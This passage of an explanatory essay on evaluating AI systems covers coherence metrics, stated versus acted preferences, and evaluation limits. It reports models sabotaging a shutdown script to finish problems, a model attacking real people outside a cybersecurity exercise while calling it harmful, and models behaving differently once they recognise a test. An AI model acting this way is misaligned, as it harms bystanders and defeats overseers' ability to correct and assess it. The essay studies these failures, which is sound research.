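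But participants can't foresee a reply's effects, and they can't always tell whether its advice is sound. An evaluator could therefore use participants' preferences to judge whether they felt understood, and ask someone else to judge whether the reply was accurate and sensible. The most informative conversations would be ones where the two judgements are likely to conflict, for example because the user is sure of something false. AttuneBench may contain few of these, since its participants were paid to discuss assigned topics and hadn't come looking for help.

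Lubrano and colleagues say that the benchmark can't validate a model for clinical use in mental health or inform safety-critical release decisions, and that developers shouldn't train models on it. They write that a high score indicates accurate prediction of the participants' preferences in these 200 conversations. Even that claim is too strong for the composite score, because only about a third of its weight is on measures of what participants wanted or preferred. The company with the bereavement chatbot could use the separate scores to check whether a new model was worse than the last at guessing what users want, but it would need other evidence before opening the service to mourners.

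## What do tests of coherence measure?

"Coherence", like "attunement", can refer to several properties of an AI system. Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more coherent, largely because their tests measure different things. Two teams have reported opposite trends in the same models' answers to the same questions.

### Four meanings

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to close her late husband's accounts with the bank, the phone company and the electricity supplier. She could call the agent incoherent for four reasons.

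| Meaning of coherence | How the agent could fail |
|---|---|
| An intelligible answer | It sends the bank a letter that makes no sense |
| The same answer when asked again | It tells her once that the bank needs a death certificate and once that it doesn't |
| Preferences that fit a utility function | It prefers phoning to writing, writing to visiting, and visiting to phoning |
| Sustained pursuit of a goal | It closes one account, then spends the afternoon comparing phone tariffs |

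The agent can have one of these properties without the others. It might write clear letters that contradict each other, or give her the same answer every time but never finish the job.

A utility function gives every option a number, and it fits an agent that always picks the option with the higher number. No utility function fits the agent in the third row, because phoning would need a higher number than writing, writing a higher number than visiting, and visiting a higher number than phoning.

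Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) note in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that researchers who score a single reply for coherence usually mean that the reply is intelligible, and often have an LLM judge this. People who worry about powerful AI tend to mean the last property in the table, because a system has to stick to a goal for a long time to carry out a harmful plan.

### Bias and variance

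In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their example of a hot mess is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

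To tell the two kinds of failure apart, they used a standard division of errors from statistics. Imagine weighing a 500-gram bag of flour on two faulty kitchen scales. One reads 530 every time. The other reads 530 half the time and 470 the other half. Both are always 30 grams out, so the average squared error is 900 for each. But the first scale's average reading is wrong by 30 grams, which statisticians call bias, while the second scale's average is exactly right and its readings vary. In general,

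error = bias² + variance

and Hägele and colleagues define

error incoherence = variance / error

The first scale scores 0/900, or 0, and the second 900/900, or 1. They chose a ratio because larger models make fewer errors of both kinds, and they wanted to know what the remaining errors are like, however many there are.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects (the benchmarks GPQA and MMLU), software repairs, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. For the multiple-choice tests, they collected 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

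Their most robust finding is that, on every task, the share of error that came from variance grew as models reasoned or acted for longer. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Even then, attempts with more reasoning than usual were more inconsistent. But long reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than short reasoning can, in which case the result reflects the questions more than any tendency of models to become incoherent as they reason. Increasing the amount of reasoning through the models' settings also slightly reduced error incoherence in most of them, which is hard to explain if longer reasoning is itself the cause.

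The findings on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions and less consistent ones on the hardest. In the imitation experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so error incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in which experts judged smarter animals, organisations and AI models to be less coherent. The survey adds little, because its questions covered both fitting a single utility function and avoiding self-undermining behaviour. Someone with many unrelated hobbies might fit a single utility function poorly but still avoid undermining themselves.

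### A borrowed word

In a post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, RobertM complained that the paper defined "incoherence" in a technical sense and then drew conclusions from the ordinary one. The paper's measure, error incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which can rise while the model becomes steadier. But the original abstract stated that in several settings larger models "are more incoherent than smaller models", which most readers would take to mean that larger models behave more erratically. In RobertM's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error incoherence close to 1, because almost all of its error is variance, but it hardly makes any errors.

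The 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" describes a fault in which a researcher builds something new, names it after a familiar human quality, and announces discoveries about that quality. One commenter compared the paper with this fault. Another objected that good players of some games vary their moves on purpose, so they would score as incoherent on a metric that treats variation as a fault. The second objection is a fair reason to use the metric only where each task has a well-defined target, but it doesn't affect the multiple-choice results.

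RobertM also accused the researchers of selective emphasis. For Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU, error incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

One of the researchers replied that the name "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The researcher also listed other kinds of coherence that the paper hadn't studied, such as whether a model's errors within one conversation are related, and conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. In a later reply, one of the team apologised for a hasty blog post but defended the paper, saying that error incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings and that the finding about length was extremely robust.

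The first version, from February 2026, used the term "incoherence". The revised blog post and the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for ICLR, a machine learning conference held later that year, use "error incoherence", but the conference abstract still describes larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings and predicts "more incoherent behavior".

Even with a better name, it is unclear whether these errors are evidence about goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a misconception, so the bias in its answers comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from a goal its makers don't want. RobertM argued that only bias from bad goals is relevant to dangerous AI. The researcher who defended the paper answered that trends measured in small systems often hold in much larger ones, and so predict the failures of future AI better than thought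 experiments do. That is a good reason to expect the ratio to follow a trend, but it doesn't show that the trend is the same for misconceptions and bad goals.

RobertM and the researcher also disagreed about whether the metric would detect a model that hides its aims. RobertM told another commenter that such a model would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. The researcher argued that the model's aims would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. RobertM's argument is stronger if the model can recognise a test, because the metric can count only the errors the model makes during the test. One commenter defended the research for making a start on the question, but still thought a well-calibrated summary would call it "extremely weak evidence" about whether advanced AI will be confused or scheming.

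### Eight answers out of nine

Graham and colleagues found a more specific problem with the metric. Suppose a model answers one multiple-choice question nine times. Let p_g be the share of answers that are correct and p_m the share that match the model's most common answer, right or wrong.

For these questions, the metric uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distances. Each answer is a single letter, so the other options have a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm. The researchers therefore replace zero with 10⁻¹². Every wrong answer then adds a fixed penalty L of about 27.6, so the average error is about (1 − p_g)L.

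To find the variance, they compare each answer with the model's "average" answer. Averaging logarithms puts almost all the weight of that average on the most common letter, so variance is roughly a count of departures from it, or (1 − p_m)L. The penalty cancels when one is divided by the other:

error incoherence ≈ (1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g)

If the model is right eight times out of nine, its most common answer is the correct one, so p_m and p_g are both 8/9. The ratio is (1/9)/(1/9), or 1, the highest possible score. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once, p_m is still 8/9 but p_g is 1/9. The ratio is (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125. The model departs from its usual answer once in nine attempts in both cases, but its incoherence score is eight times as high when it is mostly correct.

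Graham and colleagues ran these cases through the original code, along with two others, for a question with one right and two wrong options:

| The model's nine answers | Error incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One right, eight identical wrong answers | 0.125 |
| Four right, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |

The last model answers at random and scores slightly lower than the first, which is nearly always right. (The short formula would give it 1, but it assumes that one answer is clearly the most common.)

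The formula also shows that the metric can give the same score to a model that repeats one error and a model that makes several different ones. Suppose a model gives 30 answers, 20 of them correct. Whether the other ten are all B or are spread over B, C and D, p_m and p_g are both 2/3 and the ratio is 1. But a model that makes the same mistake ten times is much closer to the systematic failure that Hägele and colleagues wanted to detect.

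The total over many questions has a related problem. It is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. In this invented example, two models answer each of ten questions nine times.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first five questions | 9 identical wrong answers | 9 right answers |
| Each of the other five | 6 right, 3 wrong | 8 right, 1 wrong |
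| Departures from the usual answer | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 5 |
| Error incoherence | 15/60 = 0.25 | 5/5 = 1 |

The large model changes its answer a third as often as the small one, but its error incoherence is four times as high because there is no longer any question it always gets wrong. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported rise in error incoherence with model size.

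They then applied four other measures to the raw data for the hardest fifth of MMLU. These were the spread of a model's answers, how often two answers to the same question differ, how often an answer differs from the most common one, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), as they were on GPQA. Error incoherence, however, was higher for the largest model in Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

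There appears to be no published reply to this calculation, but Hägele and colleagues' earlier defence covers part of it. They said the metric describes the make-up of errors, not their frequency, so both findings can be true: a model can vary less overall while variance accounts for more of its remaining error. The four other measures are better for judging whether larger models contradict themselves less. The formula applies to the tests in which each answer was a single letter, whereas Hägele and colleagues mainly asked the leading models for a probability for each option. They reported much the same pattern in both formats.

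### Looking for contradictions

Graham and colleagues also built their own test, which looks for answers that no single agent could sincerely endorse. A changed answer alone doesn't show incoherence, because a coherent agent can change its answer for two other reasons.

A model's choices may suggest a preference it doesn't have, either because its instructions are ambiguous or because the test forces an indifferent model to choose. In one study, models sabotaged a script for shutting them down so that they could finish a set of problems. This looked like self-preservation, but it largely disappeared when other researchers made it clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made models choose between saving people from different countries. A model with no preference still had to name a country, and when another team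 added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

To exclude both, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that have either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. Examples include whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours, and whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the rest back. Models can reason first and answer however they like. A model that calls a question unclear every time counts as holding a single position.

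Each model answers each question 20 times. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorts the answers into groups that contradict each other, and the researchers calculate the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If they split ten and ten, H is 0.69, and if one answer contradicts the other 19, H is 0.20. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions, which in these three cases is 1, 2 and about 1.2.

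Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or 1.06 positions. Each model took a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

The researchers compared them with "model organisms", models that other researchers deliberately trained to misbehave to study misalignment. One, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave one. Another, trained on facts that match Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?"

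Earlier research usually reports how often such a model gives a misaligned reply, but a rate of 40% could come from a model with a stable bad character that it sometimes hides, or from one that switches between characters at random. Loss of ability may explain some of the contradictions, since the insecure-code model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 94% to 78%. But the Hitler model's score on that test didn't fall, so loss of ability can't explain all of them.

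Graham and colleagues checked the judge in four ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The same judge, with the answers shuffled | Same verdict on whether there was more than one position in 92% of cases |
| A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same verdict in 92% of cases |
| 87 artificial sets of answers with known groups | All sorted correctly |
| Software that groups answers by similarity of wording and meaning | Also split 95% of the sets that the judge had split |

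The first three checks are good evidence that the judge is reliable, though the artificial sets were probably easier than real ones. The last check is weaker evidence. The software found 6.3 groups per set on average and the judge only 1.5, so the software presumably also split most of the sets that the judge had left whole. None of the checks used human raters. Both judges are Anthropic models, and Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the models tested.

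In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways: neutrally, from a user who hoped for a yes, and from a user who hoped for a no. One question was whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker. On at least 17 of the 20 questions, each of the 16 models took the same position in all 60 of its answers to the question. The insecure-code model did not do this on any question. Most of the variation in its answers appeared even when the wording stayed the same, so the users' hopes explained little of it.

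### What a cautious test misses

Graham and colleagues claim high specificity for their test, meaning that it rarely calls a coherent model incoherent. They encourage this by instructing the judge not to "manufacture contradictions" and to split a group only for a concrete reason. The drawback is that the test may pass many incoherent models, and the researchers accept that a low score doesn't certify a model as coherent.

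A test that repeats a question and compares the answers can easily miss rare contradictions. If a model contradicts itself in 1% of its answers to a question, the chance of seeing this at least once in 20 answers is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The test doesn't compare answers to different questions, so a model could get full marks even if it always said that honesty matters most but always recommended a lie in a particular case. It also doesn't measure whether an agent keeps to a goal over a long task.

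The test leaves out another large area, the problems with no clear answer that people take to chatbots, such as whether to return to work a month after a husband's death. Contradictory advice on these could do real harm, but a coherent adviser might reasonably answer them in different ways, so the test has to exclude them. In Messick's terms, the researchers kept out other causes of variation by making the measure narrower. The remaining questions also resemble those that AI companies train their models to answer in a fixed way, which could favour those companies' models, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge.

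### Preferences that change with the options

Mazeika and colleagues used a different meaning of coherence. They gave models thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 510, and fitted a utility function to the answers. In the kind of function they used, each outcome has an average value μ and some random variation σ, and the probability that the model chooses A over B is

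P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two values into a probability between 0 and 1. The function fitted larger models' choices better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

A utility function's good fit to a model's choices is weaker evidence of values than it seems. Suppose a model always chose whichever outcome took more words to describe. Its preferences would be stable and never circular, and a utility function based on description length would fit them perfectly. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the outcomes and see whether the choices change in a sensible way.

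Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did this with statements from the same list. For each statement they made a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable. An invented ladder might run from a village clinic that opens one morning a month to one with a doctor on duty every day. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, such as "The town library gets a new roof", 20 times per pair. If a model prefers the basic clinic to the roof, it should also prefer the better clinic to the roof. They count a model as coherent on a ladder and a comparison statement if it chooses each version over that statement at least as often as the version one step below.

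They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the ladders, revised some by hand, and kept 100 that passed an audit by GPT-5.5. When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But on average, only 59.5% of their seven-step curves never fell. The table gives this percentage for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
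| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 models of every size, but the largest did worse than the middle one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with size. They also suggest that reasoning matters more than size, although GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned.

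Their main measure has a serious weakness, because a flat curve passes. The researchers put each version first in half of the trials, so a model that always picked the option listed first would choose the clinic exactly 50% of the time at every step and get a perfect score without reading either version. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest real score, 80.1%, but its choices showed a statistically reliable trend across the steps in only 58% of cases, the lowest of any model. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had one of the lowest scores, 25.3%, and a reliable trend in 86% of cases. The measure therefore partly rewards models that ignore the differences between versions. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

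The measure can also be too harsh. One small dip makes a whole curve fail, even though a line that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation in the average curve. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. The formula gave a choice in favour of the ladder's version a higher probability than a choice against it 92% of the time, compared with 66% after they shuffled the steps. So the models respond to what makes an outcome better, but not reliably enough to keep the options in order.

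Indifference could explain some of the reversals, because the models had to choose and had no neutral option. A person who can't decide between careers in music and law may still be undecided after the law firm offers slightly more money. If forced to choose each time, she could pick law before the offer and music after it without being confused about what she values. In line with this, models with reasoning passed the test on 89% of curves about saving lives and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom, where people find values hard to rank. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that on these subjects the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training data.

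These results are good evidence that the fitted utilities made models' preferences look more orderly than they are. They are weaker evidence about which models are most coherent, because the ranking depends on how a measure treats flat curves and small dips. They do not establish whether a model acts on the preferences it states.

### Is coherence desirable?

Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. If the widow can't predict how her agent will handle the bank from how it handled the phone company, she has to check everything it does. Hägele and colleagues worried about the opposite case, in which a powerful AI consistently pursues a goal that nobody intended. In the exchange with RobertM, one of them said that having a model whose errors are nearly all variance is a "much better position to be in", because its bad behaviour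 wouldn't follow a plan.

These views are compatible, because people can want a model to behave well consistently and also want its mistakes not to serve a common purpose. But "coherence" sounds like praise in either case. A method that makes a model more consistent could make it help people or defraud them more reliably, depending on its aims. Inconsistency can also be dangerous, as the meltdown at the power plant illustrates.

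Coherence is also a poor guide to how much harm a system could do. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that a worm may be more coherent than a human, in that its few activities fit together better, but an orca would still be safer living next to the worm than next to a human. Some variation is also useful, and another commenter, who uses language models for creative writing, considers a lack of variety a serious fault.

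Graham and colleagues' question about the four beers shows why an evaluator has to report the content of a model's answers as well as their consistency. A model that tells the driver to go ahead in all 20 answers has an entropy of 0, the best possible score. A model that gives the same advice in ten answers and warns against driving in the other ten has an entropy of 0.69, which makes it much less coherent even though it gives the dangerous advice half as often.

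## Does a good score predict good conduct in use?

A model can state orderly preferences and never act on them, and a chatbot can score 82 for attunement and still treat mourners badly. The company with the bereavement chatbot can test whether higher-scoring versions help mourners more without settling what attunement is. Similarly, researchers could test whether prolonged grief disorder predicted later harm without settling the dispute about the stages of grief.

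Someone still has to choose which outcome to measure, since a high score might predict more comfort but less time with friends. The company could pick an outcome that nearly everyone judges the same way, such as suicide attempts, but these are rare, which makes them hard to study.

### Do models act on their stated preferences?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it says it prefers. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. As in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, a utility function described the choices well, correctly predicting 94% of held-out choices.

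The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome either high or low. Three LLM judges compared the entries without seeing the promises. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect a difference in effort.

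| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version (50% = no effect) |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect of the models' preferences was much smaller than the effect of asking for good work. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the promises altogether, because their work was worse when the promised outcome was harmful.

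Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives. The evidence supports this well for the quality of written work, but preferences could still affect other behaviour. They cite an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models had similar preferences. Such a test is good evidence about which task a model will choose, but not about how well it will do a task that someone else chooses.

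Even the preferences about money that a model shows in its answers to questions may not carry over to its actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would take for itself. Errors about the other player's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

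Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied when a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour. They gave 11 models questionnaires and then tests of risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. Questions about the specific task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game, predicted behaviour much better. Within one conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across the first three tests, close to the roughly 0.47 found in people.

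But a model that can see its questionnaire answers may simply match its behaviour to them. When the researchers gave the questionnaire and the test in separate conversations, the answers still predicted behaviour for honesty and implicit bias, but not for sycophancy. The models' sycophantic behaviour varied from one conversation to the next, so no questionnaire could have predicted it well.

A better score can also predict worse conduct. In the shared conversations, the correlation for implicit bias was −0.59, so models tended to give more stereotyped answers when they had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Anyone who chose settings by their questionnaire scores would have picked the ones that produced more stereotyped answers.

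### Values that change with the task

People usually encounter a model's values while using it for some other task, such as drafting an article. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five settings: as a bare question, or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two settings. For the open model that the researchers examined most closely, rewording the question changed the choices significantly in 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the model's answers did so in 5%.

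In a second experiment, the researchers fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes. The ranking of outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the trade-offs did. Suppose that in a school essay a model gives saving a life a utility of 4 and receiving $1 million a utility of 2, so it values the life twice as much. In a news article the utilities are 5 and 1, so it values the life five times as much. The life's relative value is then 2.5 times as high in the article as in the essay. In the experiment, the median ratio between the highest and lowest relative values for a pair of outcomes was 2.47.

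Comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates exaggerates the instability, because noise pushes them apart. The typical difference between two settings was smaller, a factor of 1.55. Some individual results still changed a lot between settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when asked the bare question.

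The models' preferences may have changed, or the models may only have been imitating what a pupil or a blogger would write. Trhlik and colleagues didn't separate these explanations. The distinction matters to someone who wants to know a model's values, but less to an evaluator who wants to know what will appear in the essay. For that evaluator, a test with bare questions covers only one setting among many.

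### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise, but caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

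In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the target.

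After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who only asked questions would have scored the model highly in conditions where it always attacked.

Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked after receiving enough information to call the attack harmful when asked. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, three models showed a clear gap. The researchers suspect that the models' training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had little information about that training.

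They also built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
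| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but probably for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 did not attack mainly because the attack looked too difficult, it might do so when the attack is easier, or a more capable successor might. The stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since they come from the models' own reasoning and were often mixed, but without them the two scores would seem equally reassuring.

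### When a model recognises the test

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

When a model recognises a test, its score can be better or worse than its conduct in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is testing it, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its attack rate of 32% may be higher than it would be on a real network.

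Suppose a model recognises 80% of test conversations as tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. In conversations it takes to be real, it gives a dangerous reply 5% of the time. Its failure rate on the test is 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of conversations with real users, its failure rate there is 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%, which is 4.5 times the rate on the test. More test conversations of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 4.5%.

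Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and during ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates for the model Beam, except in tests where users try to trick it into breaking its rules. The similar rates are some reassurance that the tests look realistic, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. That internal difference doesn't prove an effect on behaviour, since it may only reflect how the test prompts are worded. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats detecting a test and behaving differently in it as separate questions.

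Some evaluators have limited their conclusions because models may recognise that they are being tested. One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. UK AISI found that two Anthropic models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but cautioned that the models might have recognised the test and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

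### Effects on users

Good conduct by the chatbot may still not lead to a good result for the user. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied results for users directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. According to OpenAI, the team registered its plans in advance and participants reported the outcomes themselves.

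Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the researchers couldn't tell whether it caused either change. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. Personal conversations went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, so neither kind was better on both outcomes. The effects on loneliness were small, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

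People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started on these measures. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent, and someone whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more.

Differences in usage time also complicate the comparison between versions. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text, and the main analysis adjusted for this difference. If an engaging version makes people talk for longer, the extra time is part of its effect, so a company deciding whether to release that version needs the unadjusted difference.

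The trial can't show whether a benchmark score predicts loneliness, because it compared only three versions of one model, GPT-4o. A benchmark that ranked the three versions at random would match the order of their users' later loneliness one time in six. To test the prediction, researchers would have to assign people to many chatbots with different scores. Adding more users to the same three versions would make each version's result more precise, but would still leave only three points to compare.

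A score for the chatbot alone may also leave out much of what determines the outcome. The same attuned reply might encourage one mourner to ring a friend and discourage another from doing so. Fang and colleagues found that people who formed emotional attachments more readily tended to be lonelier by the end of the study, and they criticise existing benchmarks for leaving out such differences.

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, chose not to call their test of chatbots a benchmark. They presented chatbots with messages from simulated people with mental health problems, and several gave dangerous replies, including to a message that hinted at suicidal thoughts. But they point out that trainee psychiatrists in the US must interview patients while examiners watch, as well as pass a written exam. A chatbot that passes a test like theirs has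 only shown that it can handle the messages in it, though failing does reveal a serious fault.

### What 200 clean conversations can rule out

Suppose the company's chatbot gets through 200 test conversations without a dangerous reply. If each conversation independently has a probability p of containing one, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. A chatbot that replies dangerously in 1% of its conversations with mourners would therefore pass the test about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

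To find the highest rate that n clean conversations leave plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper 95% bound on the failure rate.

| Conversations without a failure | Upper 95% bound |
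|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the service handles 100,000 conversations a month, a rate of 1.5% means 1,500 dangerous replies.

The bound assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real ones, and that the evaluator notices every failure. If the company ran 20 scenarios ten times each, and the chatbot always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the company has only 20 independent observations and the bound rises to about 14%. If the evaluator misses half of the dangerous replies, the bound for 200 independent conversations doubles to about 3%.

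The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same limitation. If each of the 100 scenarios is counted once, observing no attacks is compatible with an attack rate of up to about 3% in similar scenarios. Running the same scenarios again would help much less than writing new ones.

An evaluator can get a tighter upper bound on the failure rate in risky conversations by concentrating on them. If one user in 100 hints at suicide, a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains only about 30 such users, and 30 replies without a failure put the upper bound for this group at about 10%. Replying to 3,000 varied messages of this kind without a failure lowers the bound to 0.1%, provided the messages resemble what such users really write.

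### When the score becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government tries to use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

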